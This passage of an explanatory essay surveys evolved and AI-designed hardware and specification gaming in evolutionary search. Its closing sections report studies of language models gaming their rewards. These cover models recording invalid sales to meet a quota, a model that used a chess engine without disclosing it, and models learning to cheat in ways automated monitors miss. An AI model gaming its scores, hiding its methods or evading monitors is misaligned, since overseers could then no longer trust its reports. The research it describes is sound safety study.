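The analysis, though incomplete, dealt with this worry. The gates return to a fixed, stable state every time the input goes high, about a thousand times a second with the slower tone. An irregularity in the oscillation therefore has less than a thousandth of a second to develop before the next pulse stops it. Thompson and Layzell concluded that a long-term failure of this kind was highly unlikely. They were right not to call it impossible, because whatever records the length of the pulse, at least, survives the reset. The argument also doesn't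 cover ageing. If the unexplained effect changes as the silicon gets older, the frequencies that the circuit can tell apart may change too.

No practical test could have shown that the circuit would keep working correctly for years, but knowing what happens at the start of each pulse made it very likely. A partial understanding was enough for this, since Thompson and Layzell didn't need to know how the timing worked, only that everything built on top of it was regularly reset.

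### Wireless chips from a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm

Designers of wireless chips have recently gone back to searching beyond standard arrangements. The metal structures that carry and shape radio signals on a chip are hard to design because their geometry determines how signals pass through them. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from a Princeton group, explains that engineers typically start with a standard arrangement of elements and adjust it.

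In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method in *Nature Communications* that does not use the templates. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, they combined deep learning with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm proposes structures, and a neural network predicts how each one will transmit and radiate signals. According to Live Science's *Humans cannot really understand them*, the method treats each chip as one object rather than a set of existing elements to combine. It does in hours work that used to take weeks.

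Sengupta's description of the results resembles the reports about Thompson's circuit. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he said in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that he compared the layout of one amplifier to a QR code. The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

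Thompson and Layzell could not identify the physical effect they encountered, and their simulation failed because it lacked that effect. The Princeton group, by contrast, could predict its structures' behaviour well enough to have working chips manufactured. But as far as is publicly known, nobody has explained why any of these layouts has the shape it has. Explaining them part by part, as is usual, may not be possible, because a pattern designed as a whole need not contain parts with separate functions.

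The lack of an explanation matters most when a design is wrong, because an engineer who doesn't know what a piece of metal is for will struggle to fix the design. According to *AI-driven designs reshape the future of wireless chip technology*, Sengupta still wants human designers to correct errors. They can do this by measuring a chip and running the search again, much as Marchal proposed for evolved circuits.

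### Gravitational-wave detectors that people took apart

Physicists have explained more of another set of strange designs, which are for gravitational wave detectors. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects these waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. Each of its detectors sends laser light along two arms 4 kilometres long, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to look for better layouts.

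Urania represents a detector as a grid of mirrors and beamsplitters, which divide a beam of light in two. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as the reflectivity of a mirror or the distance between two of them, and a five by five grid has 463. Making a mirror completely transparent amounts to removing it, so the program can change the layout by changing the numbers.

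Like an evolutionary algorithm, Urania keeps a pool of thousands of designs, picks the better ones more often and adds a little random noise. It differs from the usual kind because it then works out how to change all the numbers at once to improve the score, and keeps going in that direction until it can improve no further. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's research group, explains that such gradient methods reach a solution far sooner than genetic algorithms when a design has hundreds of smoothly varying numbers. Thompson could not use a gradient method because his candidates were strings of bits and he had no equations that predicted their scores.

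After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. For the comparison, Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each purpose, so a design could beat it only with a better layout. The best designs were several times as sensitive as Voyager in the frequency ranges they targeted.

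LIGO's physicists had spent decades on the problem, and a computer search still found layouts they had missed. The search did not rely on random variation and selection alone, so any search that scores whole designs and doesn't require each step to make sense to a person seems to have the advantage Thompson claimed for evolution.

At first the designs "were really not comprehensible by people", Rana Adhikari said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The group began by simplifying them with a method close to Thompson's clamping. A program set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective and kept the change if the detector lost little sensitivity. This typically removed most of the lasers. The researchers then simplified the designs further by hand, and for one design they accepted half the sensitivity for a simpler layout.

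They explained three designs in detail. One, meant to detect supernovae, contains two 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the pressure of the laser beam to move them. To see what the mirrors did, the researchers set all the masses in the simulation to infinity, so that light could no longer move anything. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold and add little noise. This test is possible only in simulation, and no simulation of Thompson and Layzell's circuit reproduced its behaviour, so they could not switch off physical effects in the same way.

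Another design took months to understand, according to Quanta Magazine. It circulates the light through an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reaches the detector. The team traced the trick to principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Physicists could have reached this layout through top-down design, since they already had the theory, and now that they know the trick they can use it in their own designs.

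Most of the collection is still unexplained. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the tricks as "still completely alien" to the researchers. They have published the designs so that others can study them.

Nobody has built one of these detectors, and simulations can miss problems. Urania scored each design at 100 frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, the program produced useless detectors that were extremely sensitive only at the tested frequencies. They also found that some of the simplified designs would have too much thermal noise, caused by the random motion of warm matter, which the original search had mostly left out. To reduce it, they repeated the optimisation with the minimum length of the light paths raised from 10 centimetres to 5 metres. Thompson's chip, by contrast, was subject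 to every physical effect, known or unknown, but only under the conditions in his laboratory.

Finding such designs is getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to approximate the slow simulator, then used the simulator to check the proposed designs. Within hours, their method found better designs than direct search had found in five days. Explaining the designs has not become correspondingly faster. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that physicists will need new tools for interpreting such designs in order to use them.

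## Genetic programming and the claim to match human inventors

Thompson's circuit relied on physical effects that no simulator reproduced. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, evolved circuits in simulation, using standard components whose behaviour engineers can calculate. Engineers could read the results as ordinary circuit diagrams. Koza compared them with inventions that people had already patented, and argued that evolution can match human inventors.

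### Growing a circuit from a wire

We can draw a program in genetic programming as a tree with an instruction at each fork. A program that builds a circuit starts with what Koza calls the embryo, a very simple circuit that is often a single wire. Its instructions turn a wire into a component such as a capacitor, divide it into several wires, or connect distant points. The sizes of the components evolve along with the layout.

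A simplified example needs only one kind of fork. Suppose the instruction "tee" cuts a wire in half and runs a third wire from the cut to ground. Its three branches determine what becomes of the first half, the wire to ground and the second half, in that order. The following program puts an inductor in the signal's path and a capacitor between the signal and ground, and leaves the rest as plain wire:

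tee(inductor, capacitor, wire)

Crossover picks a point in each of two parents and replaces the branch at one point with the branch at the other. Suppose both parents are copies of this program. If the cut falls on "wire" in one copy and at the very top of the other, the whole second program takes the place of "wire":

tee(inductor, capacitor, tee(inductor, capacitor, wire))

This program builds two identical stages in a row. Two identical trees, unlike two identical bit strings, can produce a larger offspring because they can be cut at different points. The offspring will always run because every branch is a complete instruction, whereas randomly altered Fortran usually does not run.

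The finished circuit goes to a simulator as a netlist, a table with a row for each component and its connections. The simulator computes how the circuit would behave, and the fitness function measures how far that behavior is from what the engineer asked for. For most of the results in Koza's survey, simulation took most of the computing time.

### Campbell's filter

In 1996 Koza and three colleagues applied genetic programming to the design of a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The specification limited how much the strength of the low frequencies could vary and required the filter to weaken the high ones by a set amount.

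The best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor between the signal and ground. Capacitors conduct high frequencies more easily than low ones, so it diverted some of the unwanted signal to ground. The circuit fell far short of the specification, but later generations could improve on it through selection. Koza saw the same pattern in other fields. The best of the first random candidates usually has only one or a few working parts, because a random design with many parts rarely has them all in the right places with matching values.

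The final circuit was a ladder of seven stages. Each had a capacitor to ground, like the one in the first generation, and an inductor in the signal's path. Inductors resist high frequencies, so each stage weakens those frequencies further. George Campbell patented this ladder in 1917, and according to Koza the evolved filter infringes his patent.

Koza's survey doesn't give the population size or the number of generations for this run, but it lists his group's computers. The early results that matched patents came from a 64-processor machine that completed 440 trillion cycles a day. A single processor core running at 5 billion cycles a second now completes about as many.

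Koza points out that engineers can read such results because the program uses the same parts and connections that they do, and he expected this to make them trust the results more. But someone can read a design without understanding how it works, as Hillis had found with his sorting programs. Engineers understood the evolved ladder because people had worked out the theory of such filters long before.

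### Eight criteria and 76 results

Koza counts a machine-made result as "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

1. Someone has patented it in the past, it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
2. It is at least as good as a result that counted as new science when a peer-reviewed journal published it.
3. It is at least as good as a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
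4. It is publishable as new science in its own right, regardless of how it came about.
5. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have kept solving better.
6. It is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
8. It holds its own in, or wins, a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

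Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. Hillis's best sorting network fails the fifth because Green's is smaller, but it could pass the sixth because it beats the earlier human records.

Koza's 76 results include antennas, lenses, quantum algorithms, game strategies and software repairs. Patents come into 31 of them:

| What genetic programming produced | Results |
|---|---|
| A design that matches or infringes a 19th-century patent | 1 |
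| A design that matches or infringes a 20th-century patent | 21 |
| A design that matches or infringes a 21st-century patent | 7 |
| A new invention that qualified for a patent | 2 |

An evolved design can match a patented invention's function without infringing the patent, because infringement requires the design to fall within the patent's wording. Koza compares function and infringement for six circuits that people patented in 2000 and 2001, and for six lens systems patented from 1940 to 2000. In each group, only one evolved design infringed. Some of the other ten used the inventor's scientific principle in an arrangement that the patent didn't cover, and the rest did the same job in a way that looked nothing like the human solution.

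Koza explains that a specification usually has many solutions, and nothing in the program favors the one a person thought of. He adds that the fitness function leaves out some of what the inventor had in mind, consciously or not. That omission is also a reason for caution, because an inventor may have rejected a layout that was expensive to make or drifted as it warmed up, and an evolved design that meets only the written specification could have the same faults.

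The two new inventions are for controllers, which keep a machine at a target, as cruise control keeps a car at a set speed. The common PID controller responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers use tuning rules to set the strength of each response. Genetic programming found better tuning rules and other kinds of controllers that outperformed PID controllers with the usual tuning. Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter applied for a patent in 2002 and received it in 2005. The patent is better evidence of inventiveness than any rediscovery, because an invention has to be new to be patented.

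### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms, that measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for them. The original requirements were:

- The signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. This applied all the way round the satellite, at angles of 40° to 80° from the antenna's axis.
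- Little of the signal could bounce back where the antenna met the radio. The standard measure is a ratio that equals 1 when nothing bounces back. It had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency.
- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and 15 centimetres wide.

The engineers decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical arms of bent wire. Each candidate was a tree of instructions for building one arm, starting from 0.4 centimetres of wire. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length, and three others turned the building direction by a given angle around the x, y or z axis. The tree could fork, so the arm could branch. The software then copied the arm three times and spaced the four arms 90° apart.

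A simulator calculated the antenna's signal in steps of 5°. The score was the product of three penalties, so lower was better. The penalties were for reflected signal, the overall error in signal strength, and the number of directions in which the signal was too weak. The engineers designed the first penalty to reward improvement strongly until a candidate met the requirement and less strongly a little beyond it, with no further reward for reducing the reflection ratio below 1.1.

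The computer took about 10 hours to find the first design, according to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team used a second algorithm with a different encoding and fitness function, and built the best antenna from each.

While these antennas were going through flight tests, NASA changed its launch plans to put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to cover the directions within 40° of its axis, with at least about a third of the ideal antenna's strength. Four identical arms could not do this, because their symmetry leaves a blind spot along the axis.

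The engineers therefore switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build accurately. They replaced the penalty for weak directions with a penalty for a signal that varied as the satellite turned, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. They set a target for each angle, mostly well above what the mission required, and chose how much each angle should count. They changed the software and evolved a new antenna in less than a month. Measurements in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that the antenna met the new requirements.

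A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, with wires wound in a helix. Each satellite carried two antennas, so Linden and colleagues measured pairs of them on a model of the spacecraft:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna also needed fewer parts and took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved design as one of their antennas. Linden and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

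These figures compare the evolved antenna with one contractor's helix, so another engineer might have done as well. They show that the evolved antenna was good enough to fly, and nobody had to explain each bend in the wire to establish that.

The same group later evolved an antenna element for a NASA communications satellite. The specification called for two types, one that only receives and one that also transmits. The search found a single design that met both sets of requirements, which made the antenna simpler and cheaper to test.

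### The Humies

Since 2004 the main conference on evolutionary computation has given annual prizes, known as the Humies, for human-competitive results. Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the antenna in the first contest and won gold, almost two years before the launch. Entrants submit published work and explain in writing why it qualifies. The *Call For Entries* for 2027 offers 10,000 dollars in prizes and sets an "arms length" standard, under which evidence of a result's importance can't come from the entrants, their institutions or their close associates.

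Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, examined the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013. Two of the researchers had won eight Humies between them, and one of those two had been a judge. The winners came from 21 fields. Genetic programming accounted for 22 of them and genetic algorithms for 15. Twenty-nine met the criterion of being publishable as new science, but only ten met the patent criterion and nine the contest criterion.

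One winner from that decade was work in 2008 by Spector, the mathematician David Clark and three colleagues. They used genetic programming to find expressions that compute particular functions on finite algebras, which are finite sets of elements with rules for combining them. Trying every expression could take an astronomical amount of time, and the fastest known construction usually produced expressions of astronomical length. Genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or length. Clark later published new mathematical theory that grew out of this work.

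According to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page, Elliot Meyerson and four colleagues won gold in 2025 for *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*. Niki van Stein and three colleagues won silver for LLaMEA, in which a large language model helps evolve new search algorithms. In Universiteit Leiden's *Award for a method that can create even better algorithms* (2025), the LLaMEA winners describe the results as "better than the ones we currently have". The arm's-length rule excludes researchers' judgments of their own work such as this one.

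The 2026 gold went to Esteban Real and nine colleagues for AutoNumerics-Zero, which combines genetic programming with evolution strategies to discover mathematical functions. The silver winner used a search similar to a genetic algorithm to study marine fossils. One of the two bronze winners worked on interpretable programs that control a machine using camera images. The 2024 gold winner evolved "explainable" algorithms for analysing medical images. Researchers once had to defend evolved programs as black boxes, but they now present some of them as a readable alternative.

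### How much of the invention is the machine's

Neither Koza's survey nor the Humies can show how often genetic programming succeeds, because Koza listed the successes he knew of and the Humies choose the best of each year's entries. Both leave out failed attempts, such as six months spent trying to evolve a circuit without success. The 76 results prove that the method can produce results like these, but an engineer deciding whether to use it would also want to know the number of failures.

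The age of the human work matters too. Koza's group rediscovered Campbell's ladder 79 years after the patent, and they had an easier problem than Campbell because they already knew that inductors and capacitors could make a good filter and put both on the list of available parts. Rediscovery is still a fair test of a search, because the experimenters can't choose a target to suit whatever the program finds. The six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 are more persuasive, since Koza's group matched them by 2002.

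The rules of the Humies now largely reflect this objection. From 2026, matching an old patent or a past achievement no longer counts, and four criteria replace the previous eight. A result must qualify for a patent today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a hard problem, or win a regulated contest.

Human expertise is harder to separate out. Koza argued that genetic programming delivers a lot of artificial intelligence for a small amount of human intelligence, and his evidence was that the encodings contained almost no expertise. For lenses, the program used the standard table in which opticians list each surface and material, and the encoding included no laws of optics. But the simulator that traced light through each lens did contain those laws, and without it the search would have had no measure of a lens's quality.

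The antenna needed more human judgment than the lenses did. Linden and colleagues state that the engineer chooses the basic form, and engineers recognised that four arms would leave a blind spot. The first search took the computer 10 hours, while designing and building the antenna that flew took about three person-months. The search contributed the lengths and angles of the bends, which expert designers would probably not have thought of.

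Kannappan and colleagues found that many Humie winners had combined evolution with expert knowledge, and they rejected Koza's ratio as a guide to promising problems. They preferred a formula from Sipper:

A − I ≥ M<sub>ε</sub>

Here I is the intelligence that people put in, A is the intelligence that comes out, and M<sub>ε</sub> is the smallest difference worth having. People should put in everything they know, and the test is whether the machine adds something useful. Fitting 1% or 2% more transistors on a chip would be enough. Nobody has a unit for measuring A or I, so we can't use the formula to decide who deserves the credit. But it addresses a more practical question than Koza's ratio does, because an engineer with a better antenna has little reason to care that the software had a lot of help.

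The antenna project fits the view in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (2000) that the method suits exploration better than deliberate engineering. The computer explored bent wires, and the engineers reasoned about symmetry and spin. Kannappan and colleagues counted game strategies as designs, so their classing 20 of the 42 winners as design problems doesn't necessarily contradict this view. Koza's list of promising areas also sounds like exploration. It includes problems where people don't understand how the variables interact, where an approximate answer will do, and where a good simulator exists.

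### Koza's forecast

Koza expected the limits of genetic programming to recede as computers got faster. He supported this with his own group's record:

| Computer | Years | Relative speed | Human-competitive results | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | Matches for 20th-century patents |
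| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| 1,000 Pentium IIs | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | Matches for six patents from 2000 and 2001 |

The two patentable inventions came from a run of nearly 29 days on the last machine, about nine times as long as the group's usual runs.

The later results are clearly more impressive, but the number of results didn't rise with computing power. The Pentiums produced as many as a machine with about a seventieth of their power. The group also gained experience and improved its methods during these 15 years, so the table can't show how much of the progress came from computing power, and Koza claimed only a broad correlation between the two.

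In 2010 he predicted a growing flow of human-competitive results, each more intricate than the last. If computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty.

The Humies show no sign of such a flood. They list 16 entries in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 9 in 2026, when the stricter criteria came in. Prize entries are a poor measure of the field, though, because researchers who succeed with evolutionary methods may have no reason to enter. Quality has held up better than the number of entries, as winners since 2026 have had to meet a standard that Campbell's filter would not meet.

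Koza expected faster computers to run the same random changes and crossovers further, and didn't foresee how much the variation step itself would change. Large language models now propose the changes in some of the most successful systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Work with language models reached the Humies final in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and won silver in 2025. Under the current Humies rules, if a result owes most of its merit to deep learning, the judges will assess only its use of evolutionary computation or its contribution to the field. Computing power did matter, since training these models takes enormous amounts of it. But the models learn from text and code that people wrote, so their suggestions bring in human knowledge that nobody on the project chose to supply.

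## Evolved solutions to a problem nobody meant to set

Koza noted that a fitness function leaves out some of what an inventor has in mind. The evolved circuits he compared with patents still did what the patented inventions were meant to do. In other experiments the omission mattered more, and the highest-scoring candidates did something the experimenters had not wanted. Scoring well on a fitness function in a way its author did not intend is called specification gaming. Thompson saw a mild form of this when a measurement error rewarded circuits that just copied their input.

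### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger case. Paul Layzell, who had helped to analyse Thompson's circuit, later tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Designers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slow oscillators need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors.

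He had built a board with sockets for components and a triangular grid of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination. For this experiment, the board held ten transistors. A computer set the switches in less than a thousandth of a second, waited five thousandths of a second for the circuit to settle, and measured the output.

Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate. Layzell first tried rewarding only oscillation, and found that the search needed something easier to start from. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise:

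fitness = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within two thousandths of a second, and k is a constant. The lowest and highest frequencies among the samples are f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, so their ratio lowers the score of a signal whose frequency varies. A steady signal at the target frequency adds 25,000k to a. A signal that averages 24,000 cycles a second but varies between 22,000 and 26,000 adds about 81% as much. At 60 cycles a second or less, only a counted, because British mains electricity hums at 50 and Layzell did not want to mistake the hum for oscillation.

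Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 thousandths of a volt and its frequency was unstable. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves stayed steady long enough for the circuits to pass the test, which lasted two thousandths of a second.

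Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio needs, so the circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board, joined to an open switch. An open switch lets almost no current through, so even a faint voltage on the tracks had an effect. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby.

Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Once reloaded, such a circuit worked with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that failed when he disconnected the oscilloscope, because they were using it as a path to earth.

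Bird and Layzell had a fair understanding of the radios, which had solved the wrong problem, but they never worked out how the ten successful oscillators kept time. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included the stray capacitance they expected in the board did not oscillate. They suspected that the switches were involved but could not probe inside them.

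The two researchers did not regard the radio as a failure. They wanted to know how evolution produces new senses, and they argued that a simulation can't show this because it contains only the stimuli its programmer thought of. They knew of just one earlier device that had built its own sensor. In 1958 Gordon Pask grew iron threads in a dish of ferrous sulphate, rewarding useful growth with more current, until the threads could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100.

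Popular accounts have made the radio sound more impressive than it was. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* credits it with a "reliable sine wave" and presents it as a warning about machines that escape human containment. Bird and Layzell's measurements contradict the claim about the sine wave. The radio didn't escape containment either, since it received signals on an open bench and did nothing to the computers that sent them. The experimenters had kept out one outside signal, the mains hum, but had not thought of the others.

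### Falling bodies, braking aircraft and deleted files

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts by researchers of surprising results. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of jointed blocks to evolve ways of moving over land. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

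Fixing a scoring rule can also create a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced motionless towers. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a tower can't raise by standing still. The highest-scoring creatures were then long poles with a heavy head. They kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah found out why only when he watched them move.

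Robert Feldt's case depended on a fault in the simulator. In 1997 he was evolving a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. It had to brake hard without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers that seemed nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store. It rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

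In an experiment on repairing faulty programs, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though their code was plainly still broken. One program had deleted the files, so the evaluator had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that program and all the others.

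Charles Ofria worked with self-copying programs that had no fitness function. Those that copied themselves faster left more descendants, and a program could speed up by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how frequent mutations affect the programs, so he tried to hold their copying speed constant. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

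Because the test always used the same inputs, organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly otherwise. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, but organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

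### Why selection finds the gap

Layzell told Salon that he reacted to the radio with "a mixture of respect and humor". Jason Lohn, one of the designers of NASA's evolved antenna, said in the same article that evolution is "sneaky" and will exploit anything within reach. That describes the results well, but the algorithm doesn't look for loopholes, since it selects candidates by score alone. Two candidates with equal scores have equal chances of becoming parents, even if one does the intended job and the other benefits from a bug. The search therefore doesn't favor the intended solution over an unintended one, and usually finds whichever is easier to reach.

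Loopholes are often easier to evolve than the intended solution. Suppose a rigid pole 20 metres tall falls over without its foot slipping. Its middle lands 10 metres away, so its average speed over ten seconds is 1 metre per second. If creatures are scored on speed, almost any mutation that adds even a little height raises the score. Walking, by contrast, requires several joints to move in the right order, and a creature with half of that arrangement may not move at all.

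Some kinds of behaviour also take up more of the search space than others. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by small corrections, but many of the robots reached the light by spinning. A huge range of settings produces spinning, while the standard design needs a delicate balance between them. Spinning was a good solution here, and it worked better than the standard design at high speed. The same bias will favour a loophole if it is common in the search space.

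People game targets too, and Lehman and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that pressure to improve a measure tends to corrupt it. But people usually know what the target was for. Sims's creatures had no information about his purpose, and neither did the program that bred them, so everything he wanted had to be in the score or the simulator. But experts leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state. In another of the stories, an evolved lens system met the formal specification and was twice as good as the designs that earlier researchers had thought optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

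### What the stories prove

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and chose a set of "greatest hits". The collection therefore can't show how often evolution games its score, but it does show that this can happen in many kinds of system, to experienced researchers, and through faults in the score, the simulator or the test. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the score and the intention is probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but they had not measured this and suggest a survey.

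Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version, so someone who reads only published results will overestimate how often fitness functions work the first time.

In most of these stories, fixing the score or the simulator was enough, but one team of physicists gave up. They wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. They corrected their model, got another impossible result, and ended the collaboration. A collection like this can't include exploits that nobody noticed, however many there were.

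People noticed because they could judge the result by something other than its score, such as a video, an oscilloscope or a sense of how hard the problem was. Feldt became suspicious because his controllers were nearly perfect so soon. If the bug had improved braking by only 5%, it would have looked like ordinary progress. Anyone can see that a toppling pole isn't jumping, but a loophole is much harder to recognise when nobody knows what a good solution looks like. The physicists who studied Urania's gravitational-wave detectors expected strange designs, so they could not treat strangeness alone as a sign of error.

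Unintended solutions are hardest to notice when the check for them affects what survives. Ofria's test removed the fast organisms it detected and left those it missed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in language models in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. If training penalises the cheating that an automated monitor detects, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had not detected.

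Automated monitors miss a good deal of cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a test in which the language model GPT-5.2 caught 63% of the cheating in 517 recorded runs.

### Language models that game their scores

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers usually call gaming such a score reward hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models from several companies eight tasks with loopholes, such as a sales quota that a model could reach only by recording invalid sales. Every model gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. In four pairs of models, the model given further reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often than the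 model it was trained from. Telling models not to use a particular loophole usually reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it, and in ordinary use people would not know which loopholes to list.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for hazards, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In December 2026, the tracker's rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

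Cheating rates also depend on the wording and difficulty of the tasks. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's model Astra that he was evaluating its "ability to play chess", and it used a chess program without disclosing it in all 20 attempts. When he defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, it did so in none of five attempts. The model may have counted its tools as part of its ability, in which case the instructions were partly to blame for its behavior in the first 20 attempts. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating in newer Anthropic models but warns that a falling rate on a fixed set of tasks may mean only that models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

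Reinforcement learning usually relies on a gradient method, as Urania did for its detector designs. The method calculates how to adjust all of a model's internal numbers at once, instead of waiting for a useful random change as evolution does. Training can therefore reinforce a loophole soon after the model first finds it by chance. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models trained on small text-based puzzles settled on the first strategy that earned a reward and never reached the safe one. Hillis's runs had stalled in a similar way when one good network spread across its part of the grid.

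*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly by training a language model to give short answers. The score depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color" that answer was "Red", so any three characters would earn the top score. The gradient method sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. The evolutionary method, which scored randomly altered copies of the model and moved the model towards the better ones, never produced nonsense in these runs, even without a penalty.

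Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The gradient method makes a random choice at every step of an answer, which gives it more chances to find a rewarding symbol. The evolutionary method favours models whose slightly altered copies also score well, and a loophole that works only with exact settings will fail in most of those copies. The team has not confirmed this explanation, and the comparison covers one model and one task.

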